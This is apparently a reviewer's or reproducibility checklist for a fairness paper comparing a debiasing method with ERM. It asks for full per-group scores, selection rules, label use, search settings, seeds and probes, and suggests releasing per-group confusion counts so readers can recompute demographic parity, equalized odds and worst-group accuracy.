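- **Scores:** the formula for each metric, and every group's accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate under both ERM and the method.
- **Selection:** the rule that chose the final models, the data it used and the group shares in those data.
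- **Labels:** which group labels each method used to train the encoder, fit the last layer or choose settings, and whether it needs them for prediction.
- **Search:** the values tried for each method, the number of runs and computing time, the values chosen, and any runs that failed.
- **Networks:** the architecture, size and pretraining data, with a note on any method that needed a different encoder.
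- **Baselines:** which scores the researchers measured and which they copied.
- **Variation:** the result for every seed, and a margin of error for each gain and each change in gain.
- **Probes:** the data that trained them, and their accuracy on an ERM encoder.

The most useful addition would be a small file listing each group's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for every final run. Readers could then calculate demographic parity, equalized odds, worst-group accuracy and unbiased accuracy themselves and know that all four metrics describe the same network.
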